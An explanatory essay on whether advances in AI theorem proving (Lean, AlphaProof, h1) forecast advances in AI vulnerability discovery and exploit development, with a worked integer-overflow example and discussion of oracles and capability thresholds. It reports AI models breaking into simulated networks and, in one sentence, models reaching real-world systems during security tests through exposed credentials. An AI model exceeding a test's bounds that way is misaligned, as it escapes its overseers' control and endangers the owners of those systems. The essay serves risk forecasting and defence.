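# Does progress in machine theorem proving predict progress in automated exploit discovery?

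## What is being compared, and what "predict" can mean

Machine theorem proving is the use of computer programs to find and check mathematical proofs. Exploit discovery is the search for software flaws that let someone break the software's security rules, and the work of turning those flaws into working attacks. Until recently these were largely separate fields with separate tools. Since 2024, large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have become good at both. Anyone who forecasts the security risks of AI therefore has reason to ask whether a model's proof of a theorem that no earlier model could prove should lead them to expect that model, or its successor, to break more software.

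AI systems can already prove theorems and discover exploits. In November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified an AI-written proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859 (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the published evidence, found that by October 2025 AI agents could discover, confirm and patch flaws in real software without human help. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models have since broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run.

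### Proofs and the programs that check them

A proof in a mathematics journal leaves out the steps that its readers can fill in for themselves. A formal proof includes every step, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, as Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. There are usually far too many steps for anyone to check by hand, so mathematicians use a proof assistant, a program such as Lean or Rocq that provides a precise language for statements and proofs and checks what people write in it. Producing a formal proof used to be laborious. Hales gives the example of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, whose formal proof took about 20 work-years of human labour and runs to some 500,000 lines.

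A small core of the proof assistant, called the kernel, checks each proof and accepts or rejects it. (It is unrelated to an operating-system kernel, the core of a system such as Linux.) According to the Lean reference manual, Lean's kernel only checks proofs, so a bug in the software that helped to write a proof cannot make a false one pass. For instance, if an AI system's proof about all the natural numbers omits the case of zero, the kernel rejects it, however convincing the accompanying explanation. Proof search means automatically looking for a proof that the kernel accepts. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, who specialise in formal proof, write in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that AI systems have become "remarkably good" at proving theorems, both in this formal style and in ordinary mathematical prose.

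The kernel checks a proof against the statement as written, but only a reader can tell whether that statement is the one its author had in mind. A post on the mathematicians' blog Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), contains a definition that looks just like Fermat's Last Theorem: for natural numbers a, b and c, and any n of 3 or more, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, though the kernel will never accept a proof of it. This kind of slip is called misformalization.

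### Flaws and the tools that find them

*Vulnerability*, a page from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy. The policy may be explicit or implicit. MITRE's *CWE Glossary*, a standard list of terms for software weaknesses, describes it as generally implicit in the code or the programmer's assumptions. MITRE gives the example of an application that should let guests read only the files in one directory, but handles file paths so badly that they can read files elsewhere. An exploit is an input or procedure that uses a vulnerability to produce a forbidden effect. In MITRE's example, it would be the request that gets a guest a file from outside the permitted directory.

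Someone proving a theorem in Lean starts with a written statement of what to prove, but someone looking for vulnerabilities often has to work out what rule the software should follow before showing that the software breaks it.

Automated bug-hunting is older than language models, and two of its techniques come up repeatedly in comparisons with proving. Fuzzing means running a program on very many generated inputs and watching for failures. For example, an engineer might have an image viewer open a million garbled pictures overnight, then check which ones crashed it. ETSI's *Security Testing Terminology and Concepts*, from the European telecommunications standards body, lists monitoring tools separately from the fuzzers that send the inputs. Symbolic execution means running the program on unknowns instead of concrete values and using a solver to find which inputs would reach a given point.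 If a program fails only when three times its input plus one equals 3,001, a fuzzer may try a great many numbers before it reaches 1,000, while a solver finds it by solving the equation.

All of these methods need an oracle, something that automatically decides whether an attempt has succeeded. In proof search, the oracle is the kernel. In security, it varies from test to test, and the appendix to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes several examples. In the ExploitGym benchmark, a model shows that it can run code of its choosing by reading a secret string. In CyberGym, the model must crash a program, and the crash counts only if it does not also happen on the patched version.

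A language model's harness is the tools, context and control loop that let it carry out a task. *Import AI 442*, an issue of Clark's newsletter on AI research, describes a harness for mathematics called Numina-Lean-Agent, which connects a general coding model to Lean, gives it a search engine for existing theorems, and lets it consult other models when it gets stuck. A team used it to solve every problem in the 2025 Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition. Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses on a task, as opposed to the computation used to train it. AISI, for example, has let models use 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) on attempts at a simulated network.

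### Finding a flaw, exploiting it, breaking in

The term "AI hacking" often covers several jobs that should be forecast separately. Two of these are vulnerability discovery, which is finding a flaw, and exploit development, which is turning a known flaw into a working exploit. Epoch AI illustrates the difference with a buffer overflow, an error in which a program writes more data into a section of memory than it can hold. Discovering the flaw means reading the code to find the line where this can happen. Exploiting it means finding an input that corrupts the memory in just the right way to crash the program or make it run the attacker's instructions. "Exploit discovery" covers both jobs.

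Exploit construction and vulnerability discovery do not have to improve at the same speed. Epoch AI pooled about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit construction. It found that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the existing trend (the 90% interval runs from 3 to 13 months). The evidence on discovery was less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In curl, a code library that people and AI scanners had already searched thoroughly, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

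The claim that theorem proving predicts "cyber capability" is too vague to test, because it might be true of developing exploits but false of discovering flaws, or the reverse. The two skills are also related. Epoch AI attributes part of the new model's low false-alarm rate to its skill with exploits, since a working exploit shows that a suspected flaw is real.

Breaking into a system takes more than a working exploit. An intruder must also reach the target, avoid setting off alarms, and keep a foothold once inside. Lbath and colleagues end their assessment at the proof that a vulnerability is real, and leave intrusion out of scope. That seems right, because events in 2026 suggest that either intrusion or exploit discovery can advance without the other. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September onwards, but none of the weaknesses the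 attackers used were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Models from four large AI companies reached real-world systems during security tests that summer, and most of these cases involved basic means such as reusing exposed credentials (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). The number of newly disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, but Lbath and colleagues found no noticeable change in the time between disclosure and attack.

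There is also reason to expect any link with theorem proving to be weaker for intrusion. A failed proof uses only computing time, so a system can fail ten thousand times before it succeeds, whereas an intruder who fails that often on a live network has probably alerted somebody. Exploit development on one's own copy of the software is much closer to proving in this respect, because failed attempts don't alert anyone.

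### Shared cause, transfer and leading indicator

If exploit scores tend to rise when proof scores rise, at least three facts could explain why proof scores "predict" exploit scores, and they are easy to confuse.

The most ordinary possibility is a shared cause, in which general models improve and both skills rise with them. Clark offers some support for this, describing a shift in AI for mathematics from highly specialised systems towards general models with the right tools. In the same issue, he reports an experiment by Sean Heelan, an independent researcher, in which two general models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, did very well at writing exploits for a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a simple JavaScript interpreter. A shared cause would produce general models that do well at both tasks, but we would see the same result if practice at proofs had helped with the exploits, so this evidence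 does little to distinguish the two explanations.

A shared cause can raise both proof and exploit scores even if learning to prove theorems does not help with exploits. Suppose a company trains a larger model on more data of every kind, and both scores go up in the same release. The company then trains one copy further on nothing but Lean proofs, and that copy proves more theorems but exploits no more flaws than before. The first rise in proof scores also could not have been used to forecast the rise in exploit scores, because both rose at the same time.

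Transfer is a stronger, causal claim that training on proofs itself makes a model better at exploits. It might do so because both tasks require keeping track of many conditions over a long chain of steps. Suppose general models don't improve for a year, but one team trains an old model only on proofs, and its exploit score rises in step with its proof score. General progress could not explain the rise in the exploit score, so this would be evidence of transfer. But the proof scores would have given no advance notice, because both scores rose together.

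Proving is a leading indicator if it improves first and exploit discovery follows after a fairly steady interval, so that the earlier rise serves as a warning. The same models need not do both. Suppose that some companies build specialised provers and others build specialised bug-finders, and that the security companies copy whatever training method worked in mathematics, about a year later. Progress in proving would then give about a year's notice for as long as the copying continued, even though no model got better at finding exploits by practising proofs.

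Which of these claims matters depends on the decision being made. Leading AI companies set thresholds of cyber capability that, as Lbath and colleagues note, determine the safeguards a model needs before release. A model can reach the "High" level in OpenAI's framework, in the wording that Clark quotes, by "automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". A company applying such a threshold should worry about transfer. If transfer holds, heavy training on proofs also moves a model towards the threshold, even if nobody intended it, and the company ought to repeat its cyber tests afterwards. If there is only a shared cause, a narrow theorem prover gives no such reason for concern, however many theorems it proves.

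A shared cause is more useful to outsiders. Suppose a company announces that a general model it has not released has proved a major theorem, but publishes no cyber results. A regulator that believes theorem proving and exploit discovery share a cause can raise its estimate of what the model could already do to software, and ask for cyber tests before release. Because this inference is about the model's present abilities, it gives the regulator no advance warning.

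Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic's partners searched their own software with Mythos Preview, made sense only if they could fix many flaws before attackers had comparable models. The leading-indicator claim is the relevant one for deciding when to start the next such programme, and the length of the lead matters as much as its existence. Maintainers commonly get 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder publishes the details, and Lbath and colleagues cite evidence that a patch for client software can then take more than six months to reach 90% of the machines in an enterprise. If progress in theorem proving came three weeks before progress in exploit discovery, it would be a leading indicator but almost no help to the people who schedule patching.

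## Proofs and exploits as objects a computer can check

One reason to expect a link between theorem proving and exploit discovery is that both search for a finite piece of text or data that is hard to find but comparatively easy to check. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) describes current AI systems for both tasks as the same loop, in which a statistical model proposes candidates, a program checks each one, and the system keeps those that pass.

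This resemblance alone is weak evidence. Sudoku solutions and the prime factors of large numbers are also hard to find and easy to check, but progress at Sudoku would not be a good basis for forecasting software attacks. Because a computer can check both proofs and exploits, the method of making many attempts and learning from those that pass can work in both fields. Whether the skills also overlap depends on the kind of reasoning that produces a proof or an exploit. A very small program is enough to begin examining that reasoning.

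### A length check that fails

The program receives two lengths, a and b, each 8 bits long and so between 0 and 255. It adds them to check that the data will fit, then copies a bytes into a buffer that holds 100. The sum also has only 8 bits, so it wraps round to 0 at 256, like a car's odometer after its last digit. The program goes ahead if the wrapped sum is at most 100. For the copy to be safe, this theorem would have to be true:

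*For every a and b from 0 to 255, if (a + b) mod 256 ≤ 100, then a ≤ 100.*

Here "mod 256" means the remainder after division by 256. The theorem is false. If a is 200 and b is 60, the sum is 260, which wraps to 4 and passes the check. The program then copies 200 bytes into a buffer with room for 100 and overwrites the memory beyond it.

A pair is bad if a is between 101 and 255, so that the copy overflows, and the wrapped sum is 100 or less. There are 155 such values of a. For each, the wrapped sum takes every value from 0 to 255 exactly once as b runs from 0 to 255, so 101 values of b bring it to 100 or less. That makes 155 × 101 = 15,655 bad pairs out of 65,536, or 23.9%, so random guessing would find one in about four tries. With 32-bit lengths and the same buffer, only about one pair in 42.5 million would be bad, but checking a suggested pair would still take one addition and two comparisons.

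A solver needs no luck in either case. The query is whether any a and b satisfy both (a + b) mod 256 ≤ 100 and a > 100. For this program the solver answers yes and supplies a pair, which is the counterexample. Now suppose the programmer repairs the code by giving the sum 16 bits, so that it cannot wrap. The query becomes whether a + b ≤ 100 and a > 100 can both hold. They cannot, since b is never negative, and the solver's "no" establishes the safety theorem for the repaired program. A single query settles the matter either way, because a proof and a counterexample are the two possible answers to one question. (Real programs produce far larger queries, which solvers cannot always answer in a reasonable time.)

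This case supports the idea that skill at proving carries over to finding flaws about as strongly as any could, because someone trying to prove the theorem would get stuck on exactly the wrapped sums that an attacker wants.

### "For every input" and "there is an input"

The safety theorem covers every input, while the attacker needs only one that breaks it. Logicians write Π₁ for such "for every" claims and Σ₁ for "there is" claims, hence Kang and Kim's title. One example, called a witness, proves a "there is" claim. Passed tests prove a "for every" claim only if they cover every case. Tests could cover all 65,536 pairs for the buffer program, but a machine with n bits of memory has up to 2ⁿ states, too many to list for a real computer. A safety proof has to cover them all at once, usually with an invariant, a property that holds at the start, that every step of the program preserves, and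 that rules out the forbidden event.

Searching for a proof has the same logical form as searching for an exploit, although the comparison so far makes theorem proving look more like defence than attack. The claim that a statement *has a proof* is a "there is" claim, with the proof as its witness, even when the statement itself begins with "for every". The witnesses differ in content, since an exploit is one concrete case and a proof is often an argument about infinitely many. The search for counterexamples to conjectures is probably the mathematical work closest to exploitation.

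Both searches are also semi-decidable, which means some procedure eventually answers yes whenever yes is correct, but may run forever otherwise. A proof search can go through every possible text in order of length and have the kernel check each. An exploit search can try every input, for longer and longer runs. Neither is practical, and neither can be turned into a procedure that always stops with the right answer. Church proved in 1936 that no procedure sorts every mathematical statement into provable and unprovable.

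The best-known result for programs is Rice's theorem. If some programs have a property and others lack it, and the property depends only on what programs compute, then no procedure can tell for every program whether it has that property. Breaking a security rule is something a program does while running, not a property of the function it computes, so Kang and Kim use the argument behind the theorem rather than the theorem itself. They take a program known to break the rule and make it carry out a harmless computation first. The combined program breaks the rule only if that computation finishes. A perfect safety checker could therefore tell which computations finish, which Turing showed no procedure can do in general.

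Undecidability does not prevent anyone from proving a particular theorem or breaking a particular program. Kang and Kim also prove that no amount of training removes the limit, because a better model changes only the order in which candidates arrive. That order is what matters most to a forecaster, since a model that puts good candidates first finds more proofs or exploits on the same budget. Undecidability does not determine how many more, but it does mean that a failed search remains poor evidence of safety. This matters little to mathematicians, but a defender may keep relying on flawed software because nobody has found the flaw yet.

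### Proving that a bug is present

Most program logics are designed to show that software is correct. In 2020 O'Hearn published incorrectness logic, which is designed to show that software has bugs. Bruni and Gori (2024), in *Program analysis*, compare it with the logic Hoare introduced in 1969. Both logics describe a program's starting states and end states. In Hoare logic, a claim is true if every end state the program can reach from a permitted start fits the description. The description may also include states that never occur, so Hoare logic is good for proving safety but causes false alarms when used to find bugs. In incorrectness logic, a claim is true if the program can reach every end state in the description from some permitted start. The description may leave out most of what the program does, but it includes only end states that can occur.

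In the buffer program, "an overflow with a = 200 and b = 60" is a valid incorrectness claim, and so is the full set of 15,655 bad pairs. Adding the pair a = 200, b = 10 to either claim would make it invalid, because the sum of 210 fails the check and the copy never happens. Once someone has derived an incorrectness claim for the overflow, any correctness theorem that rules the overflow out must be false. O'Hearn calls this the principle of denial.

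*Finding Real Bugs in Big Programs with Incorrectness Logic* (Le, Raad and colleagues, 2022) describes an analyser built on this logic that found 15 new bugs in large programs. A language model can now write the proofs. In *Mizzle*, Moine, Westrick and Tassarotti (2026) required Claude Opus 5.5 to back each bug report with a proof that the Rocq proof assistant accepts. Their test programs ran several threads at once and contained bugs that appear only when the threads' steps interleave in a particular order. In 34 of the programs, two threads could access the same memory without proper coordination. The model proved the bug in all three runs on every program, at an average cost of $0.43. ThreadSanitizer, a tool that monitors programs as they run, reported the bug in 31 of the 34 after a hundred runs of each. The model also found and proved two previously unknown bugs in an OCaml library,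 one of which showed up in only about 1 in 20,000 runs of a script written to provoke it.

Proof-writing works better than testing here because whoever writes the proof can choose the rare interleaving that triggers the bug. But the experiment was easier for the model than ordinary bug-hunting would be, because the test programs were at most 62 lines long and the prompt told the model that each contained a bug. Moine and colleagues say they measured the cost of certifying bugs, not the ability to find them. A better prover should make bug reports more trustworthy, which matters when maintainers are overwhelmed by false ones, but it doesn't necessarily help find more vulnerabilities.

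### From a bug to a weird machine

The pair a = 200, b = 60 shows that the buffer program has a flaw, but not what an attacker could do with the 100 stray bytes. *Exploit Programming* (Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, 2011), an influential account of how attackers use such flaws, describes an exploit as a program written entirely in input data. Its instructions are fragments of the target's own behaviour, which the attacker strings together to do something new. The paper calls the accidental computer that runs this program a "weird machine".

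A constructive proof shows that something exists by producing it. Bratus and colleagues argue that an exploit is a constructive proof that the target can perform a computation its designers thought impossible. They recall an old hoax warning that an email could take over the computer of anyone who read it. Experts laughed because plain text could not do that, but email programs later began to accept messages containing active code. Peers check exploits and study them for reusable tricks, as they do with proofs, but exploits can also be run, which most proofs cannot. Bratus and colleagues see exploits as the counterpart of correctness proofs such as the one for seL4, a formally verified operating-system kernel.

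Dullien turned this picture into definitions in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*. He starts with the machine the programmer meant to build, described as a set of states and the permitted moves between them. The real software imitates that machine on a general-purpose computer. Some of the computer's states represent intended states, others occur briefly during moves between them, and the rest are weird states. If a flaw puts the computer into a weird state, the software keeps applying its ordinary operations, which were not designed for that state, and further input steers it through more unplanned states. Exploitation means choosing the starting conditions, entering the weird state and then supplying inputs until they break a security rule. *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (2019) gives a related definition in terms of programming languages, in which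 an exploit is an attack whose behaviour no code in the program's source language could reproduce.

Dullien then compares two versions of a small server that stores up to 5,000 secrets, each under its own password. He assumes, unrealistically, that the attacker can flip any one bit of memory outside a few protected cells at any moment. One version keeps its data in linked lists, where each entry records the location of the next. Dullien shows a sequence of inputs that, with one flipped bit, extracts someone else's secret. The other version uses a plain array. For this version, he proves that an attacker without the flip could achieve the same results with at most 10,000 extra interactions, so the flip gives no significant advantage.

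One worked example of an attack was enough to show that the first version was exploitable, but showing that the second was not took an argument about every possible attacker. Dullien notes that experts often get this second kind of judgement wrong and declare flaws harmless that others later exploit. An exploit writer has to study the code and the weird state to learn an instruction set that nobody designed. Writing an exploit resembles proving in that each step must leave the right conditions for the next, but the rules are different for every target.

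### Where the likeness breaks down

Unlike a theorem prover, a vulnerability hunter often has no written statement to start from and no particular place to look. Dullien argues that one cannot even define a flaw without knowing what a bug-free version of the program would do. This difficulty is not apparent in the buffer program, because "do not write past the end of a buffer" is a rule for all software. But a rule such as "only the customer and the accounts team may see this invoice" is specific to one product, and perhaps nobody ever wrote it down.

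Pedhapati's *How to Make AI Hack like a Human* calls vulnerability hunting "adversarial theorem proving" and distinguishes known propositions, which describe familiar kinds of flaw in new code, from propositions that the searcher has to invent. Pedhapati estimates that the familiar kinds make up 60–70% of vulnerabilities in real web applications. This is only a rough guess, since he gives no data and his company, Hacktron, works mainly on finding those kinds. If it is roughly right, the statement to prove is already known for most web flaws, and better proving could plausibly help with them. For the rest, the hard part is guessing what the software ought to forbid, and proof benchmarks that supply the statement do not measure that ability.

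Barring bugs, a proof assistant's kernel applies the same standard to every proof in its language, while each security oracle detects only some kinds of harm.

| Oracle | What it accepts | What it can miss or misjudge |
|---|---|---|
| Proof assistant's kernel | A complete proof of the statement as written | Whether the statement says what its author meant |
| Crash detector | An input that makes the program fail | Harm that leaves the program running; failures of no use to an attacker |
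| Exploitability test | An attack that demonstrates a particular power, such as reading a secret file | Powers that nobody has written a test for |
| Checked incorrectness proof | A derivation that the program reaches a bad state | Gaps between the real language and its formal model |

The choice of oracle strongly affects the results. In *Antiproof*, Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues (2026) scanned 50 widely used open-source projects and found 17,574 suspected flaws. Their crash oracle, which also checked rules other than memory safety, accepted demonstrations of 1,212 of them. A stricter oracle, which required an attack on a realistic installation, accepted 510. For the FreeBSD operating system, the count fell from 180 to 3. The other 177 are not necessarily harmless, because a rejected attempt, like a failed proof, shows only that this attempt failed.

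An ordinary crash detector can also miss the worst flaws. Shakevsky and colleagues describe one in a remote-login program that let attackers without a password take full control of more than 212,000 devices exposed to the internet. The flaw corrupted no memory, so the usual detectors did not flag it. Information leaks can be even harder to detect. If a login page responds slightly more slowly when a username exists, each response looks normal by itself, and only comparing two responses reveals the leak. *Compositional Vulnerability Detection with Insecurity Separation Logic* (2021) therefore extends incorrectness reasoning to pairs of runs, and *Outcome Logic* (2023) argues more generally that O'Hearn's logic does not cover every kind of bug.

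A better prover would not close this gap by itself, because somebody has to decide what counts as harm and build a test for it. But a few good tests can cover many kinds of flaws. One test in *Antiproof* checks whether an attack can make the target run a script that writes a random secret to a file. It can confirm flaws from nine of the ten weakness classes that attackers exploited most in 2025. Each new test of this kind makes another part of security more like proof search.

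The last difference is that a running system, unlike a theorem, has many hidden parts. In *What is the AGI in Offensive Security?*, Cho (2026) puts the analogy in its strongest form by modeling the target as a state machine and an attack as a search for a string of inputs that drives the machine to the attacker's goal. He assumes that the target is digital and computable and that its inputs and outputs are discrete symbols, and concludes that a language model could in principle approximate any attacker's strategy. The same reasoning applies to any computable skill that works on symbols, so it gives little indication of how hard exploit discovery is to learn.

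Cho's attacker also sees only the target's outputs, never its state. A common defence places data at random addresses in memory, which the attacker cannot deduce without some information about them. Better reasoning can suggest an experiment that might make the system leak an address, but the attacker still has to run it. Timing raises a similar problem. One of the faulty programs in *Mizzle* often needed more than a thousand runs before it failed. Even after a prover establishes that an interleaving of operations can occur and cause a failure, an attacker has to make it happen on a machine that other people are using.

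## How machines search for proofs

Lean shows someone writing a proof which facts are established and which goals remain, and updates this list after every step, whereas an attacker sees only what a running system sends back. Every design for automated proof search relies on feedback like Lean's. The designs differ mainly in how much the machine writes between checks, and in whether a search program or the model itself selects what to try next.

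### One step at a time

People usually write Lean proofs with tactics, small programs that each carry out one step of the argument. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) gives an example from a proof that for any number n there is a prime larger than n. A good opening tactic names p as the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Once someone has thought of n! + 1, it is routine to show that p is prime and larger than n. If p were no larger than n, it would divide both n! and n! + 1, and therefore 1, which is impossible.

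In the oldest design that uses language models, a model suggests tactics and a separate search program decides which ones to follow up. *HILBERT* (Varambally, Voice et al., 2025) traces such models back to GPT-f in 2020. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li et al., 2026) describes a recent version for Isabelle, another proof assistant. Its input is a proof state, meaning the known facts and the open goals. A small language model trained on the individual steps of human proofs suggests several next steps, and Isabelle runs each one. The search program tries to repair the steps Isabelle rejects, for instance by substituting a similar lemma (a minor theorem used in proving a larger one). It discards any new state that repeats an earlier one or has a counterexample. It then moves to the unexplored state whose preceding steps the model rated most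 probable, and repeats the process. The output is a list of steps from the theorem to a state with no goals left.

This design gets a lot out of little data, since a five-step human proof supplies five training examples. But *Seed-Prover* (2025), from the Chinese company ByteDance, argues that working line by line is often too fine-grained for high-level reasoning.

### Learning from the kernel's verdicts

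Human-written formal proofs are scarce. Mathlib, Lean's main library of definitions and proved theorems, gave Hubert and colleagues only about 300,000 examples of tactics for training AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover. Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trying things and receiving a score, reduces the need for human-written proofs because Lean can check an attempted proof of any statement, including one nobody has proved.

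To get enough statements, the team used a version of Google's Gemini model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal ones. Mistranslations did little harm because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statements. It chose at random which to attempt. A network with 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) suggested tactics and estimated how many more steps the proof would need. A tree search used these suggestions and estimates to decide which partial proofs to extend. Each tactic lowered the score by one point, so shorter proofs scored better. The network then learned from the proofs and disproofs that Lean had verified, and guided the next round of searches.

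At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students, AlphaProof proved three of the five problems outside geometry. Together with a separate geometry system, it scored at the silver-medal level after days of computing. For the hardest problems, it generated variants, such as simpler versions, and trained on them before returning to the originals.

Seed-Prover writes an entire proof before Lean checks it, and during training it received a reward of 1 if Lean accepted the proof and 0 otherwise. Because this reward gives no credit for a nearly correct proof, the ByteDance team trained the model to state and prove useful lemmas first, which Lean can check separately and later attempts can reuse. On the hardest problems, the system proposes about 5,000 conjectures, tries to prove or disprove each, and uses the best few hundred results in the main proof.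 Together with a geometry engine, it proved five of the six Olympiad problems in 2025. Revising proofs in response to Lean's error messages helped greatly. One problem from 2022 took 8,192 independent attempts without revision, but a budget equivalent to at most 256 with it.

These specialised provers wrote good Lean but were worse at mathematics than general models. Varambally and colleagues cite a comparison on PutnamBench, a set of past Putnam competition problems, in which general reasoning models solved about 83% in ordinary prose and the best public provers solved 13% in Lean. Their system, Hilbert, used both kinds of model. A general model wrote a proof in prose and turned it into a Lean outline with gaps, which a specialised prover tried to fill. If both models failed on a gap, the general model divided it into smaller ones. Hilbert solved 462 of 660 problems, or 70%.

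### A general model in a loop

The specialist half of that partnership soon became unnecessary. In 2025 a researcher at Galois, a software verification company, tried some specialised provers on a few example tasks, and none of them really helped. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* explains that proving a stated theorem is only a small part of the work, because someone also has to choose the concepts, express them in Lean, break large theorems into lemmas and work out why Lean has rejected a piece of code. Claude Code, an agent for ordinary programming, could do all of these to some extent. When the researcher used it to formalize an old paper on concurrent programs, it wrote nearly all of the 2,535 lines that covered about half the project. The researcher still thought this had been slower than working by hand, because the agent occasionally got a concept wrong and then built on the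 mistake.

*h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) tests how far this approach can go with newer models. Its harness, also called h1, starts with a Lean file that contains a formal statement and a gap where the proof should go. The model edits the file a little at a time. After every edit, Lean compiles the file to check the proof so far and returns any errors and open goals. The model can also search Mathlib, look up definitions and try out fragments. When it submits the file or reaches its turn limit, a separate validator compares the result with the original statement and rejects proofs with unfinished steps or added assumptions.

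When the validator rejects an attempt, a language model summarizes the verified progress, lessons from failed attempts and useful lemmas in the record. Work resumes from the current file with that summary, and this repeats until the validator accepts a proof or the budget runs out. h1 does not prescribe how to divide up a problem or which approach to try.

With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, h1 solved 670 of PutnamBench's 672 problems in one run each. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, it solved 90 of the 100 problems in FATE-X, a set of algebra problems at or above the level of a PhD qualifying exam. It also solved 78 of the 100 in FC100-solved, a random sample from Formal Conjectures, a collection of research conjectures written in Lean. Mathematicians already know how to prove everything in that sample. Moalla and colleagues also ran h1 on 236 targets from the collection that they had selected as open, and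 it settled eight, including the existence of a particular quantum state and a conjecture that each term of a certain number sequence follows from the previous four by a simple formula.

Moalla and colleagues compared harnesses that used the same model, because h1 benefited from recent models and its high scores alone would not show that a simple loop is as good as an elaborate one.

| Test | Model in both systems | Solved by h1 | Solved by the other system |
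|---|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench (672 problems) | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 598 | Goedel-Architect: 597, over four runs |
| Putnam 2025 (12) | Opus 4.5 | 7 | Numina without its prose prover: 4 |
| FormalQualBench (23, PhD-exam level) | Opus 4.7 | 9 | MerLean: 10 |
| 100 PutnamBench problems | Gemini 3 Flash | 69 | AxProverBase: 18 |
| FATE-X (100) | Opus 4.8 | 83 | Claude Code: 63 |

Goedel-Architect and MerLean follow workflows that people designed. Goedel-Architect, for example, maps out the lemmas a proof will need and assigns separate agents to them. On PutnamBench, h1 did as well as Goedel-Architect for an estimated $1.08 per problem, compared with $1.47. Numina solved all twelve Putnam problems of 2025 but needed a special workflow and a $1,000 budget for the hardest one. GPT-5.2, working alone in h1, also solved all twelve, and the hardest cost $81.52.

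The match is imperfect. MerLean led h1 by one problem until the team gave h1 the next version of the model, Opus 4.8, with which h1 solved 13. AlphaProof Nexus, a more elaborate Google DeepMind system, also solved one open problem on which all sixteen of h1's attempts failed. Some models may also have seen benchmark problems in training, which could make a simple loop look better than it is. This is less likely to affect the Putnam 2025 comparison, because Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 predate the problems or their solutions.

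The last two rows of the table, AxProverBase and Claude Code, are also simple loops, and they show that the details of a simple loop matter. AxProverBase rewrites the whole proof after each round of feedback, and 42% of its failed compilations stopped at an invalid library import. That error cannot happen in h1, because the file already imports all of Mathlib. Claude Code improved from 63 to 73 on FATE-X when Moalla and colleagues gave it h1's instructions and Lean tools. It still trailed h1, partly because it could stop without calling the validator or give up after a rejection.

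### What a proof score now measures

AlphaProof's network could only suggest Lean tactics, so its success at the Olympiad was no evidence that it could attack a web browser. GPT-5.6 Sol is a general model, and the people who run it on Lean could give it a debugger instead. When such a model gets better at proofs, that is evidence about a system that could also search for exploits. A shared cause of progress in the two fields is therefore more plausible than it was in 2024, when the best provers were specialists. In h1, the general model DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 43 FATE-X problems, against a published 34 for the specialist prover Leanstral 1.5, and it matched AlphaProof's 50 on FC100-solved at an estimated cost of less than 30 cents per problem.

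However, a general-purpose model can still have been trained heavily on proofs. The Galois researcher thought Anthropic probably trains its models on Lean mathematics. If so, some of the recent gains may come from that training rather than from broader improvement. The h1 comparisons cannot separate these two causes because they vary the harness but not the model's training.

A forecaster could easily mistake a better harness for a better model. Moving Gemini 3 Flash from the AxProverBase harness to h1 raised its score from 18 to 69 without any change to the model. A forecaster who made that mistake would raise their estimate of the model's hacking ability for no reason. Comparing models in the same harness, such as Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in h1, is more informative. Moalla and colleagues expect their lessons about interfaces to carry over to other agents that work against a checker, such as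 those for software verification, but they tested only Lean.

### Proofs of millions of lines

A harness that works on one file is too small for the largest proofs of 2026. In August, dozens of Claude agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Their task was to translate a known proof, a later simplification of the one Wiles published in 1995, into Lean. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, many early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after the team moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that records dependencies between theorems. The model was general-purpose, and the humans contributed only occasional remarks about priorities.

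The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has about 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that it contains 29,511 theorems, and that agents usually checked whether a statement was true before others tried to prove it, which caught several false ones early. The finished proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and a comparison tool confirmed that it proves Mathlib's statement of the theorem. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human effort to formalize the same theorem, writes on Xena that he ran out of memory when he first tried to compile the code. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

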